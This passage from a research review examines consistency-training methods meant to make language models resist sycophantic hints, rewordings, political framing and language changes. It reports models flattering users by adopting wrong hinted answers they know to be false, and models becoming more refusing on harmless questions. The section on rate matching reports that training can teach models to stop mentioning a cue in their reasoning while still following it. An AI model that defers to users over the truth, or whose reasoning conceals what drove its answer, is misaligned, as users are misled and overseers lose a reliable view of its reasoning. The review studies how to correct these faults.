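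Like Chua and colleagues, they also trained a version of BCT with hints in varied positions, four in all. This version also protected against hints at the very end of the prompt, where ordinary BCT had done little for Gemma and made Llama worse. On Llama, however, varying the positions halved the protection against hints at the start. The position effect described earlier therefore comes partly from training on hints in one place.

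Gupta and colleagues also tried using the answer key to teach the model that some hints are right. When the hint was right and the model's clean answer was wrong, they trained it on the correct answer. They dropped the other questions on which the clean answer was wrong. The model kept more of its response to correct hints but also followed more wrong ones, so the change had mostly weakened the training overall. Gupta and colleagues point to other work in which reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs instead of giving it text to imitate, preserved the benefit of correct hints. That training rewarded correct answers, so it needed labels, which consistency training is meant to do without.

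### Scoring the model's own answers

BCT trains the model on responses that it wrote to prompts without a hint. When a later prompt contains a hint, the model's reasoning may begin "The user is confident that it's D", and the saved responses contain no examples of how to continue well from there. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (Han, Fujimoto and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by training the model on its own answers to the wrapped prompt. "On-policy" means that the training text comes from the model in its current state.

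The method starts with two copies of one model, a student that changes and a teacher that stays frozen. The student reads the wrapped prompt and writes an answer. The teacher reads the clean prompt followed by the student's answer, and computes how probable each token would have been. For token $y_t$, the training signal is

$$\delta_t=\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid y_{<t},x_{\text{wrapped}})-\log\pi_T(y_t\mid y_{<t},x_{\text{clean}})$$

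where $y_{<t}$ is everything the student has written so far and $\pi_T$ gives the teacher's probabilities. Suppose the student is about to name its answer and gives the hinted option C a probability of 0.6, while the teacher gives it 0.1. If the student writes C, $\delta_t$ is $\log 6$, or about 1.8, and training makes C less likely. If it writes D, to which it gave 0.3 and the teacher 0.8, $\delta_t$ is about −1 and training makes D more likely. Averaged over the student's own choices, $\delta_t$ is the reverse Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the teacher, a measure of the difference between two distributions that is zero only when they match. "Reverse" means that the average runs over what the student writes. BCT in effect averages over what the teacher writes.

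Han and colleagues trained three open models on 14,222 prompt pairs and tested them on 2,000 other questions, each with up to three different wrong hints. Averaged over the models, 15.4% of answers matched the user's wrong suggestion before training, 11.2% after BCT-style supervised fine-tuning and 8.1% after on-policy training. The table lists the results in the same order, as percentages except for the biased reasoning rate, which is in points.

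| Model | Gave the hinted wrong answer | Biased reasoning rate | Same answer with and without the hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 16.5, 12.9, 8.6 | 10.3, 6.6, 2.5 | 84.3, 84.6, 89.5 |
| Nemotron-30B | 18.8, 12.0, 8.9 | 13.3, 6.6, 3.5 | 78.4, 86.0, 86.7 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 10.9, 8.7, 6.7 | 5.6, 3.3, 1.2 | 86.2, 87.6, 90.3 |

Subtracting the biased reasoning rate from how often the model gives the hinted answer leaves the errors it would have made anyway. These errors averaged about 5.7% before training and stayed at that level under both methods. On-policy training removed about three quarters of the hint's effect without changing these errors, as one would expect from a method that copies the clean answer. Accuracy on clean prompts also hardly changed.

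On Qwen3-8B, supervised fine-tuning cut the hint's effect by about a third, but the model gave the same answer to both prompts no more often than before. Even after on-policy training, its two answers differed on about one question in ten. A hint can therefore change the model's answer without making it more likely to choose the hinted option, so a low sycophancy score doesn't guarantee stable answers.

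Several responses that Han and colleagues describe suggest that models often know the right answer when they give a sycophantic one. One question asked which factor raises the risk of lung cancer, and the prompt claimed that a leading expert favoured saturated fat. In its reasoning, the untrained Qwen3-8B recalled a trial in which smokers who took high doses of beta-carotene developed more lung cancer, identified beta-carotene as the likely answer, and then gave saturated fat because the expert favoured it. The model trained with supervised fine-tuning did the same. After on-policy training, Qwen3-8B answered beta-carotene. The untrained model already had the right information under the wrapped prompt, so on-policy training had no separate stores of information to merge and instead changed which consideration decided the answer.

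In other cases, the hint makes the model stop reasoning before it reaches the answer. On a physics problem with the hint "THE ANSWER IS C", the untrained Nemotron-30B gave C without any working. The supervised version set up the correct equations but gave C without solving them, while the on-policy version worked through the algebra to the correct answer, D. These examples are hand-picked, so they can't show how common each failure is. But they do show that the same sycophancy score can cover both a model that knows the answer and overrides it, and one that never works it out.

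Consistency training can also damage unrelated abilities. When Han and colleagues trained gpt-oss-20b against sycophancy, supervised fine-tuning lowered its scores on tests of science, mathematics and instruction following by 15 to 35 points, while on-policy training lowered them by no more than about 7. Their training against jailbreaks did the most damage. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, gpt-oss-20b fell from 90.6% to 6.8% with BCT, but only to 88.4% with on-policy training. Qwen3-8B lost about as much with either method, falling from 80.8% to 57.4% with BCT and to 59.2% with on-policy training, so "minimal capability degradation" fits some models much better than others. Both methods made the models far more resistant to jailbreaks, and on-policy training did so more reliably.

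The collapse of gpt-oss-20b may be due more to that training run than to BCT. Chua and colleagues' model lost only one or two points of accuracy, and half of its training data was ordinary instructions. By contrast, Han and colleagues describe a baseline that trains on the prompt pairs alone. However, leaving out the instructions had done GPT-3.5 very little harm, so this difference is unlikely to explain the whole collapse.

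### Recalling a fact without a reminder

Han and colleagues also tested extra text that helps the model, rather than distracting it as in the experiments so far. The teacher sees a question and a relevant safety fact, while the student sees only the question and is trained to respond as the teacher would. In one training example, a user asks how to use dry ice to cool a storage room with no airflow. The teacher's prompt includes a warning that dry ice needs ventilation because it gives off carbon dioxide, and the student has to give that warning without seeing it in the prompt.

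Learning to ignore a hint would not help here, because this test covers implied facts. According to Han and colleagues, the original fault is that the model has the knowledge but does not use it when a question is only loosely related to it, much like Jack with apartment 23-H.

The researchers trained the models on 54 facts about medicines, older people, chemicals and computer security, and tested them on 50 other facts, about animals, children and outdoor activities. Each test fact had about 114 prompts on average. For each fact, the researchers calculated the share of prompts on which a model passed. The model's score was the proportion of facts that reached a given threshold, averaged over nine thresholds. Most of the thresholds were above 80%, so a model could not get a high score by giving each warning only occasionally. On-policy training beat supervised fine-tuning on two of three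 models and matched it on the third.

The experiment is informative because the training and test facts are separate. One test prompt asks for a snack recipe with whole cherry tomatoes for a 20-month-old. After on-policy training, Qwen3-4B declined to give one and explained that whole cherry tomatoes are a choking hazard, especially for children under two. Nothing in the training data concerned children's food, so the model must already have had that information, and after training an ordinary recipe request was enough to elicit it. After supervised fine-tuning, the same model gave a recipe in which the tomatoes could be "halved or left whole".

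So the training can, at least in some cases, widen a model's access to knowledge it already has. How often it does so is harder to tell, because a model can pass without recalling anything. The grader accepted a warning, a safer alternative or a plain refusal, so a model that had only become more cautious about any question involving a toddler could score well. Han and colleagues checked for this with harmless questions on similar topics. Two models did at least as well on them as before training, but Llama-3.1-8B's score fell from 0.89 to 0.81. The check was limited, since it counted only one-sentence refusals as failures.

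The teacher's prompt creates another ambiguity because it contained both the fact and an instruction to inform users of relevant safety concerns. The student could have learned from the instruction to look for hazards in every request, which would improve its score on new topics without changing how it stores facts about them. Testing a teacher given the instruction but not the fact would help separate the two effects. Asking the untrained model about each test fact directly would also help. If training widens access to stored facts, most of the improvement should come on facts that the untrained model could already state.

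Han and colleagues use the untrained model's performance with the correct fact in its prompt as an upper limit on the safety knowledge "already latent in the base weights". This limit is generous because a model can repeat a fact from its prompt whether or not it already knew it.

Even a habit of looking for hazards would be more than output smoothing, because it changes what the model does with facts that the training never mentioned. In Elga and Rayo's access table, the habit adds information to the row for recipe requests that was previously only in the row for safety questions. This falls short of full integration, since the habit might cover only hazards. But it is still the best evidence among the experiments with added text that consistency training can do more than teach a model to ignore a cue.

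### When the model stops mentioning the cue

A clean response never mentions a hint, because the clean prompt doesn't contain one. BCT trains the model to reproduce that response in full, so it penalises both following the hint and writing about it. A model could lower its loss by learning to leave the hint out of its reasoning while still letting it affect the answer. Its reasoning would then be a less reliable guide to what influenced the answer.

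Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, found evidence that this happens. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and gpt-oss-20b on fairly easy questions with one kind of cue, an argument for a wrong option that the user claims to have read somewhere. They then tested the models on very difficult multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, using that cue and five others. For each question, they compared one response with the cue to one without it. If the cue had apparently changed the answer to the hinted option, they checked whether the response contained any text that would make no sense without the cue.

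After BCT, both models mentioned the cue far less often in these cases, both for the trained cue and on average across the five others. A control trained on clean prompts stayed close to the original rate, so ordinary fine-tuning doesn't explain the drop. In these responses, the model's reasoning looked more like reasoning from a clean prompt, but its answer still followed the cue. This form of output smoothing removes evidence that would help someone notice it.

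Imran and colleagues' alternative, rate-matching consistency training, ignores the wording of the response and compares only how often the model gives the hinted answer. The trainer samples 128 responses to the wrapped prompt and 128 to the clean one. Let $p_{\text{wrapped}}$ and $p_{\text{clean}}$ be the shares that choose the hinted option, and let $T_i$ be 1 if response $i$ chooses it and 0 if not. Each response to the wrapped prompt then earns the reward

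$$r_i=-(p_{\text{wrapped}}-p_{\text{clean}})(T_i-p_{\text{wrapped}})$$

If the model chooses the hinted option 40% of the time with the cue and 5% without it, a response with that answer gets a reward of −0.35 × 0.6 = −0.21, and a response with any other answer gets 0.35 × 0.4 = +0.14. Reinforcement learning then makes the hinted answer rarer, and the rewards shrink to zero as the two rates converge. A response that includes "the argument you read is wrong, because..." gets the same reward as one that reaches the same answer without mentioning the argument.

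On the trained cue, BCT reduced switches to the hinted option more than rate matching did. On the five other cues, the two methods did equally well for Llama. For gpt-oss-20b, only rate matching significantly reduced switches on average, mainly because BCT made the model more likely to defend a wrong answer planted in its earlier reply. Rate matching did not significantly reduce mentions of any untrained cue on either model, but it did reduce mentions of the trained cue on gpt-oss-20b, so it does not remove the problem completely.

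Rate matching needs few questions but a lot of computation. It worked with 64 questions, while BCT needed about 2,000 before its effect was significant. But rate matching used 128 responses to each of two prompts per question, or 16,384 responses in all, while BCT trained on 4,096 examples, half of them ordinary instructions.

The difficulty of the test questions complicates these results. The original models answered only about 11 to 13% of them correctly on clean prompts, so many answers must have been guesses, and a guess can match the hinted option by chance. Once training has removed many of the switches that the cue caused, chance switches make up a larger share of those that remain. The model has no particular reason to mention the cue when it switches by chance, so the rate of mentions could fall without any concealment. This can't be the whole explanation, because rate matching reduced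 switches on Llama's untrained cues just as much and mentions did not fall significantly. But chance switches may make the effect look larger than it is, and repeating the experiment on questions that the models can usually answer would give clearer evidence.

Chua and colleagues had checked for mentions in their own experiments, in 1,040 responses that followed a cue. GPT-3.5 mentioned the user's suggestion in 4% of the relevant cases before BCT and in none afterwards. Mentions were so rare to begin with that the training had little to suppress. The problem matters more for newer models that discuss the user's message at length before answering.

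On-policy consistency training may have the same side effect. Its teacher isn't shown the hint either, so it will usually give a low probability to a sentence such as "the user thinks it's D", and the student will learn to avoid writing it. Han and colleagues' measures of sycophancy do not count such mentions. In one of their examples, the user asked for an "unbiased opinion" on why D, a wrong answer, was right. After on-policy training, gpt-oss-20b wrote in its reasoning that the user wanted a case for D, then rejected D and gave the correct answer. So the training does not always suppress mentions, but we can't tell from one response how often it does.

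Matching only the rate of an answer also leaves more ways to satisfy the objective. When Gupta and colleagues applied rate matching to Gemma, the model came to answer D on 54% of questions that contained no cue. A model that favours one letter regardless of the question is consistent in a useless way, like the medical model that answered "Yes" to every question. After adjusting for this preference, they found that rate matching did about as well as BCT on cues Gemma had not been trained on, though it still clearly outperformed BCT on Llama. Imran and colleagues describe an optional reward that keeps answers to questions without cues near their original rates, which should discourage such drift, but they did not use it in their experiments.

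### Use in released models

No developer appears to have said publicly that it used BCT, on-policy consistency training or rate matching to train a released model. Imran and colleagues cite a 2025 post in which Anthropic describes using reinforcement learning to make Claude resist instructions planted in web pages. The aim is similar, but a model can learn to resist planted instructions without being trained to match its answers across prompts. Apart from GPT-3.5, these experiments used open models with 2 to 30 billion parameters, and the methods' effect on the largest current models is still unknown.

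## Experiments with rephrased questions and changed answer formats

BCT did not make GPT-3.5 more consistent across rewordings, but its training data contained no rewordings. Other researchers have trained models on rewordings, or trained them to give matching answers in different formats. These methods raise agreement, often on questions and paraphrases that were not in the training data. Accuracy improves less reliably, and several of the largest gains came from methods that also used correct answers.

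### One fact in many wordings

*Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, by Elazar and colleagues, introduced ParaRel, a set of 328 sentence patterns for 38 relations, such as the one between a television series and its first network. "Homeland premiered on ___" and "Homeland originally aired on ___" should get the same answer. The researchers took patterns from earlier datasets and Wikipedia, wrote more themselves, and had two other experts correct them all. They then tested BERT, an early Google model that fills in blanks, restricting it to the possible answers for each relation.

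With one standard pattern per relation, the larger BERT model got 48.1% of facts right. Two patterns for the same fact produced the same answer 61.1% of the time. At least one pattern produced the correct answer for 65.7% of facts, but every pattern did so for only 29.5%. Consistency training could help with the remaining 36% or so, which the model got right with some patterns but not all. Some of those correct answers must be luck, since a model with eight or nine tries at a fact will sometimes guess right. Ignorance also explains part of the disagreement, since pairs of patterns agreed 65.2% of the time on facts that BERT got right at least once, and 48.1% on the rest.

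Elazar and colleagues trained BERT with an added loss on the difference between its answer probabilities for two paraphrases of a fact. BERT became more consistent on relations left out of the training, though still far from fully consistent. Memorised answers can't explain this improvement, because learning which network aired a series doesn't help with where someone was born. They treated correctness as a separate goal and measured it separately, which matters because a program that always gives the most common answer for a relation is perfectly consistent on their test but only 23.1% accurate.

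Training can push a model towards that kind of program, as it did with the medical model that answered "Yes" to everything. Zhou, He and colleagues (2022), in *Prompt Consistency for Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, looked for a safeguard that needs no labels. They trained a model to make the same prediction about an unlabelled example under several different task prompts. To limit the damage, they updated only a small set of added parameters and chose when to stop by Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance:

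$$\kappa=\frac{P-P_e}{1-P_e}$$

Here $P$ is the observed agreement and $P_e$ is the agreement expected from how often the model gives each answer. Suppose a model says "Yes" 95% of the time regardless of the question. Its answers to two prompts will agree on about 90.5% of questions by chance, so an observed agreement of 90.5% gives a kappa of zero. The method beat the untrained model on nine of eleven datasets. However, kappa can't detect wrong answers that vary from question to question but stay the same under every prompt.

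### Writing an answer and judging it

Changing a question's format can make a model's answers as inconsistent as changing its wording can. A model may answer "Canberra" when asked for the capital of Australia, then answer "No" when asked whether Canberra is the capital. Researchers call the model the generator when it produces an answer and the validator when the same model judges one.

Li, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of Language Models*, had a model answer questions and then judge its own answers. They fine-tuned the model on the answers and judgements from cases where the two agreed. In Alpaca-30B, a small model by current standards, agreement rose from 60% to 93%, and it also rose on tasks outside the training data. Both the answers and the judgements became more accurate, although the training used no labels.

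Writing an answer and checking it are less alike than answering two paraphrases of a question, so their errors should overlap less. A filter that keeps only the answers a model both writes and marks correct should therefore discard more wrong answers than right ones. But a model that firmly believes Sydney is Australia's capital will write "Sydney", mark it correct, and then be trained on the pair. This matters most when researchers use agreement between formats to select labels for a model that starts with a false answer.

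### Rewarding agreement in retrieval systems

Many deployed systems search a collection of documents before they answer, a design known as retrieval-augmented generation. Rewording a question can change the answer in two ways, because the search may return different documents and the model may respond differently to the same ones. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval Augmented Systems With Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) separates these effects. Using the same documents for every paraphrase makes the answers considerably more consistent, but the model still reacts to the wording. With Llama-3.1-8B on a trivia dataset, answers to paraphrases agreed 77.8% of the time when the system searched separately for each paraphrase, and 88.5% when the documents were the same. On a harder dataset of questions that combine several facts, the figures were 48.2% and 69.7%.

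The study's training method uses reinforcement learning. The model writes $g$ answers to each of $n$ paraphrases, and answer $j$ to paraphrase $i$ earns its average similarity to the answers for the other paraphrases:

$$r_{ij}=\frac{1}{(n-1)g}\sum_{u\neq i}\sum_{m=1}^{g}\mathrm{sim}(o_{ij},o_{um})$$

The researchers used six paraphrases and four answers to each. To save computation, they compared each answer with only three others, measuring similarity by shared words and short phrases. The reward works like a soft majority vote and has the same risk of spreading a common wrong answer.

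For datasets with short answers, the main version of the method adds a reward for correctness. A smaller experiment with Qwen2.5-3B on the trivia questions shows what each reward contributes. All figures are percentages.

| Reward used in training | Answer matches exactly | Correct answer appears somewhere in the response | Answers agree across paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 42.0 | 58.0 | 73.0 |
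| Agreement only | 51.5 | 59.0 | 79.0 |
| Correctness only | 54.0 | 60.4 | 75.0 |
| Both | 60.0 | 68.0 | 81.8 |

The study cites the rise in exact-match accuracy from 42.0% to 51.5% as evidence that agreement alone improves accuracy. But the more lenient measure rose by only one point. The most likely explanation is that the model mainly learned to leave out extra words that spoil an exact match, and found few correct answers that it had missed before. The two rewards together did much better than either alone, so agreement seems to help when correct answers are also available.

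On two datasets with long answers, the researchers did not reward correctness and used only a small penalty for drifting from the original model. Agreement among Llama's answers rose from 62.8% to 72.7% on the first dataset and from 53.2% to 59.3% on the second. Its accuracy, as graded by another model, rose from 74% to 78% on the first and fell from 61% to 59% on the second. These accuracy differences may be noise, and the study gives no error bars. Qwen's accuracy on the first dataset rose much more, from 38% to 58%. However, the untrained Qwen reached 52% when it sampled words with moderate randomness instead of always choosing the most probable one, so much of that gain may not have needed training.

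Llama-3.1-70B wrote the paraphrases for both training and testing, so the results don't establish how well the method handles rewordings from people or other models. A Llama model trained on either set of long-answer questions also became more consistent on the other, with accuracy unchanged in one case and four points lower in the other. When the researchers rewarded similar meaning instead of shared words, the wording of the answers varied more while agreement in content stayed about the same, which shows that the model had not simply settled on stock phrases.

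Agreement rose most where paraphrases had retrieved mostly different documents, from 41.5% to 55.2%. Where the documents mostly overlapped, it rose from 64.9% to 67.5%. A model could achieve this by finding what the different documents have in common, which would be a form of integration, or by relying less on the documents and answering from memory. To help distinguish these explanations, researchers could add a new fact to the documents for one paraphrase and check whether the model still uses it.

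The study suggests that agreement might favour the truth because correct answers recur across wordings and documents more reliably than invented ones. This assumes that the correct answer is the more common one when answers conflict, which isn't true of the self-consistent errors described earlier. The study also argues that being consistently wrong is better than being inconsistently wrong, because inconsistent errors are less predictable. This undervalues disagreement as a warning, since someone who asks twice and gets two different answers knows to check. The study itself says that a consistently wrong system may look more authoritative.

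### Searching for the paraphrases that fail

Ordinary paraphrases may be too easy to teach a model much. In *Hallucination-R1*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a separate model to write harder ones. In the first stage, this generator was rewarded for paraphrases that kept a question's meaning and differed from one another. In the second, it received a larger reward when a paraphrase made another model, Qwen2.5-3B, wrongly answer a question it had answered correctly in the original wording. A large model, DeepSeek-V3, checked that each paraphrase kept the original meaning, and those that failed received no reward.

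The resulting paraphrases also caused errors in models that were not used in the training. Yu and colleagues took simple factual questions that each model had answered correctly and gave the model five paraphrases of each question. At least one paraphrase caused an error on 86.7% of questions for Qwen2.5-3B and 26.0% for GPT-5. Stronger models were much more consistent.

The researchers then fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on the paraphrases, paired with the correct answers. Because this needs an answer key, it is ordinary supervised training on varied wordings and not consistency training, but it still shows what good paraphrase data can do. For the test, four generators each wrote eight paraphrases per question, and the researchers kept those that DeepSeek-V3 judged equivalent. The table gives the percentage of correct answers before and after fine-tuning, on test questions from the same dataset as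 the training questions.

| Who wrote the test paraphrases | Average over paraphrases | Right on every paraphrase | Right on at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| The training generator | 21.2 → 26.4 | 6.1 → 16.9 | 38.3 → 35.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 21.6 → 26.3 | 5.7 → 18.3 | 42.0 → 36.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 22.2 → 26.7 | 6.3 → 18.7 | 41.2 → 35.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 24.5 → 27.4 | 10.8 → 19.1 | 40.8 → 35.9 |

The gains were as large on paraphrases from other generators as on those from the training generator, except for a somewhat smaller gain on Qwen3-8B's, so the model had not just adapted to one style of rewording. The gains were smaller on PopQA, a different set of factual questions, where the share of questions the model answered correctly in every DeepSeek-V3 paraphrase rose from 6.1% to 10.6%.

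The right-hand column is relevant to the question of consistent error. With DeepSeek-V3's paraphrases, the share of questions that the model got right under some wordings but not others fell from 36.3% to 17.6%. Two thirds of that net fall was matched by a rise in questions it got right under every wording, and one third by a rise in questions it got wrong under every wording. Some of the lost correct answers were probably lucky guesses. But the model still became consistently wrong on a good share of its divided questions, even though it was always trained on correct answers. A method that takes its targets from the model itself has less to push it toward the correct answer.

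Yu and colleagues think the model became more consistent on questions it could already answer but learned few new facts. That seems plausible, but they did not compare the model with one fine-tuned on the original questions alone. Fine-tuning on any set of short factual questions might make answers more consistent, just as self-training without hints made GPT-3.5 less sycophantic.

### Asking around the fact

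Rewording a question tests one fact from several sides. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, instead asked about the facts around it. One of their questions concerns the Brazilian who was a vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012. A model that knows about Marcelo Viana should also be able to answer questions about his career. They built a set of 2,000 facts with about eight such neighbours each, and defined a score that combines accuracy on the target question with accuracy on its $m$ neighbours:

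$$S=\hat p(\text{target correct})\times\prod_{i=1}^{m}\hat p(\text{neighbour } i \text{ correct})^{1/m}$$

Each $\hat p$ is the share of repeated samples that are correct. The product is a geometric mean, which falls sharply if the model almost never gets one of the neighbours right. Xu and colleagues call the score Neighbor-Consistency Belief, but it measures correctness against an answer key, so a model with a coherent set of false beliefs about Viana would score close to zero.

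The researchers tested whether the score predicts resistance to pressure. They used only facts that a model had answered correctly in all 30 samples, which count as equally secure by an ordinary measure of consistency. They then showed the model statements attributed to other agents, which either named a wrong person or said true but distracting things about that person. The table compares the 35% of facts with the lowest scores to the 35% with the highest.

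| Model | Loss of accuracy, low scorers (%) | Loss of accuracy, high scorers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 25.7 | 16.0 |
| Qwen3-30B | 28.8 | 17.6 |
| Qwen3-30B, with extended reasoning | 22.6 | 11.3 |
| OLMo2-32B | 28.3 | 18.7 |

The score is a useful but far from perfect predictor, since models abandoned facts with well-known neighbours clearly less often but still abandoned some of them. The difference persisted across Qwen2.5 models from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. This doesn't show that knowing the neighbours makes a fact more stable. A model trained on a lot of text about a subject will know more facts about it, and that training alone may make each fact more stable. To show that the connections matter, researchers would have to teach a model the neighbours and see whether the original fact became harder to change.

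Xu and colleagues used a different intervention to try to make newly taught facts more secure. They chose 100 facts that Qwen2.5-32B got wrong and fine-tuned it on many paraphrases of each question and answer. The model then answered 92.4% of the questions correctly when asked plainly but only 20.1% after hearing from the simulated peers, so the training had made the answers easy to retrieve but not robust.

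They then made two copies of this model. The frozen copy received only the question, while the other received a passage of text followed by the question. The passage contained either related facts or general background. Training made the second copy's answer probabilities match the frozen copy's. This is the same method as training with clean and wrapped prompts, except that passages replace the hints. Accuracy after peer pressure rose to 58.1%, and accuracy after misleading documents rose from 41.6% to 63.0%. Accuracy on plain questions hardly changed.

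That gain is substantial, and it carried over from neutral passages to deliberate pressure. But Xu and colleagues' method, Structure-Aware Training, doesn't involve asking the model the neighbouring questions. A model that had learned to ignore whatever comes before a question would do just as well, so the result doesn't show whether the new facts became better connected to the rest of the model's knowledge. Xu and colleagues also warn that someone could use such training to protect false information from corrective evidence.

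### When the paired questions differ

The retrieval study found that its paraphrasing model sometimes reworded a question in a way that could change the right answer. Asked to reword a question about a person's nationality, to which the answer was "American", the model asked about the person's "ethnic background". An American may have Irish or Korean ancestry, so a model that answers the two questions differently may be right both times, and training it to give the same answer to both would make one of them wrong.

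On one dataset, such slips caused nearly all of the drop in average accuracy that had looked like sensitivity to wording. The untrained system matched the correct answer exactly on 37.0% of the original questions but only 27.4% of the paraphrases. When the researchers gave the paraphrasing model the correct answer and told it to keep that answer valid, the second figure rose to 36.4%. Because they used an answer key to write these pairs, even the agreement-only training on short questions depended on one. They wrote the long-answer paraphrases without it.

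A generator rewarded for finding failures has a stronger incentive to change the question, because a slight shift in meaning that the judge misses can cause a correct answer to be marked wrong. In *Hallucination-R1*, people who checked a sample judged 83% of first paraphrases to be equivalent, while DeepSeek-V3 approved 87.5% across the full set. The sample was random, so the rate of mistakes among paraphrases that caused failures could be higher. Such mistakes can't explain why a single paraphrase made Qwen2.5-3B fail on 48% of the questions it had answered correctly in that dataset. But GPT-5 failed on only 6.2%, and if the judge had wrongly approved 4% of the paraphrases given to GPT-5, most of those failures might not be real.

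A model can give different answers to two perfect paraphrases of a question and be right both times. If the question asks for a country that borders Greece, "Albania" and "Bulgaria" are both correct. ParaRel's consistency measure leaves out relations with more than one correct answer, as does the revised version of the set in *The Effect of Scaling, Retrieval Augmentation and Form on the Factual Consistency* (2023). Most questions that people ask a chatbot are less clear-cut, and a loss that penalises every difference between answers would also penalise legitimate differences.

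Political consistency training deliberately pairs different questions. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) made the same request about topics that play similar roles on opposite sides of American politics, such as Obama and Reagan, or gun control and Second Amendment rights. In one example, GPT-5.5 wrote a long, detailed criticism of Christianity, but declined a "blanket attack" on Islam and offered a narrower critique of particular laws and movements. Because the facts about each topic differ, the two answers should match in how fully the model engages and how fairly it frames the subject, rather than in their text.

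A model can be equally fair to both sides by hedging everything, or equally helpful to both by writing whatever propaganda the user requests, so Phan and colleagues trained on both standards at once. On prompts that test framing, they multiplied the score for balance by a score for helpfulness, so that a balanced but empty answer scored zero. After training on about 1,000 prompts, Qwen3-14B's score for even framing rose from 20.9% to 61.5%, and its score for helpfulness from 51.6% to 95.1%. The best of the other models tested, Grok 4.1 Fast, scored 47.4% and 87.6%. Gemini 3.1 Pro judged the answers during training and GPT-5.5 judged them in the test, so the model had not simply learned to score well with one judge.

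For framing, the judge places each answer on a scale between a left-leaning and a right-leaning example on the same topic, and answers at the midpoint score highest. The training does not compare the two answers in a pair directly, so their consistency depends on whether the two midpoints are equally fair. That is a political judgement, as is the decision to treat two topics as counterparts.

The effect extended beyond political writing. Phan and colleagues asked the model to choose between outcomes affecting the lives of different groups, and inferred how much value it placed on each. After training, its valuations were closer to equal in all four categories they summarised, and in two the distance from equality fell by more than half. The training prompts had not asked for choices like these, so the model had learned more than a balanced prose style. Equal treatment is easy to defend when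 the choice is between people's lives, but equally favourable answers about two policies would be a mistake if one had much better evidence behind it.

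## Experiments across languages

Translating a factual question changes nearly every word but usually leaves the right answer the same. Translation is therefore a harder test of consistency than paraphrasing, which often keeps many of the same words. An English question and its Swahili translation may share only a name, and in Chinese even the name may be written differently. Many facts also appear far more often in English text than in any other language, so a model may be able to use them only in English.

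### Missing facts and unreached facts

If a model answers a question correctly in English but not in Swahili, it may have learned the fact only as a pattern in English text, which it can't use to answer in Swahili. Alternatively, it may have stored the fact in a form that could serve both languages, but fail to recognise the subject's Swahili name or to express the answer in Swahili. In the first case, consistency training can only help by teaching the model the fact again in Swahili. In the second, training that repairs the model's access to stored facts should also help with facts that the training never covered.

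Some direct evidence suggests that a model can have a fact but fail to produce it in the language of the question. *PolyFact* (von Rad, Arts and colleagues, 2026) studied OLMo-2, a 7-billion-parameter model trained mostly on English, by checking how highly the correct answer ranked among possible next tokens at each layer. For a Spanish question whose answer was "Londres", the English form "London" ranked high in the later layers while "Londres" stayed low. A Chinese question showed a similar pattern, but two chosen examples can't show how common it is.

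Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency*, tested 12 models on 2,619 facts in 17 languages. They asked each model to recall a fact and, separately, to translate the names of its subject and object. When a model translated names well between two languages, it also tended to recall the same facts in both. Across the 136 language pairs, the correlation was above 0.7 for subjects and above 0.5 for objects. This could simply mean that models do better at both tasks when they have read more text in the two languages. But when the researchers added the subject's English name to prompts in other languages, recall and consistency improved substantially. The English name of a country doesn't reveal its capital, so the models must have already stored at least some of the facts they had failed to recall.

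### Measuring agreement across languages

One common measure, the Jaccard index, is the number of facts a model gets right in both of two languages divided by the number it gets right in at least one, so shared mistakes do not raise the score. If a model gets 60 facts right in English and 40 in Swahili, including 30 it gets right in both, the index is 30/70, or 43%.

RankC measures agreement whether or not the answers are correct. It ranks $M$ candidate answers by their probability in each language and compares the two rankings:

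$$\text{RankC}=\sum_{j=1}^{M} w_j\,P@j,\qquad w_j=\frac{e^{M-j}}{\sum_{k=1}^{M}e^{M-k}}$$

Here $P@j$ is the share of the top $j$ answers that the two rankings have in common. With four options, the weights are about 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03, so the first choice matters most. Swapping the top two answers in one language lowers the score from 100% to 36%. Two unrelated rankings of four options score about 38% on average, so a RankC of 50% is only about 12 points above chance. Two identical rankings score 100% even if their top answer is wrong.

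### How DCO combines two languages

Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Language Models for Crosslingual Consistency*, developed direct consistency optimization (DCO), which von Rad and colleagues later included in their comparison. It starts from a definition of consistency based on a round trip. Take an English question, translate it into Swahili, have the model answer in Swahili, and translate the answer back. If the model is consistent, this should produce the same distribution of answers as asking in English. Formally, the model is consistent to within $\varepsilon$ on a question $x_1$ if, for some $T>0$,

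$$D_f\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x_1)\,\big\|\,R(\cdot\mid x_1)^{T}\big)\le\varepsilon$$

where $\pi$ is the model's answer distribution, $R$ is the round-trip distribution and $D_f$ is a measure of the difference between distributions. Raising $R$ to the power $T$, and rescaling it to add up to one, makes it sharper or flatter without changing the order of the answers. The definition therefore allows the two languages to differ in confidence. This is sensible, because one Gemma model gave "Paris" a probability of 0.90 after "The capital of France is" but only 0.13 after the German equivalent.

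The training objective balances agreement against change. Let $\rho$ be a frozen copy of the original model, and let $x_2$ and $y_2$ be exact translations of the question $x_1$ and answer $y_1$. For the first language, training minimises

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x_1)\,\big\|\,\rho(\cdot\mid x_1)\big)-\beta_1\,\mathbb{E}_{y_1\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\log\rho(y_2\mid x_2)\big]$$

The KL term penalises drift from the original model, and the other term rewards answers that the original model finds probable in the other language. The objective for the second language is the same with the languages swapped and a weight of $\beta_2$. Combining the logarithms turns the whole expression into a single KL divergence from a fixed target, plus a constant, so the best possible model is that target:

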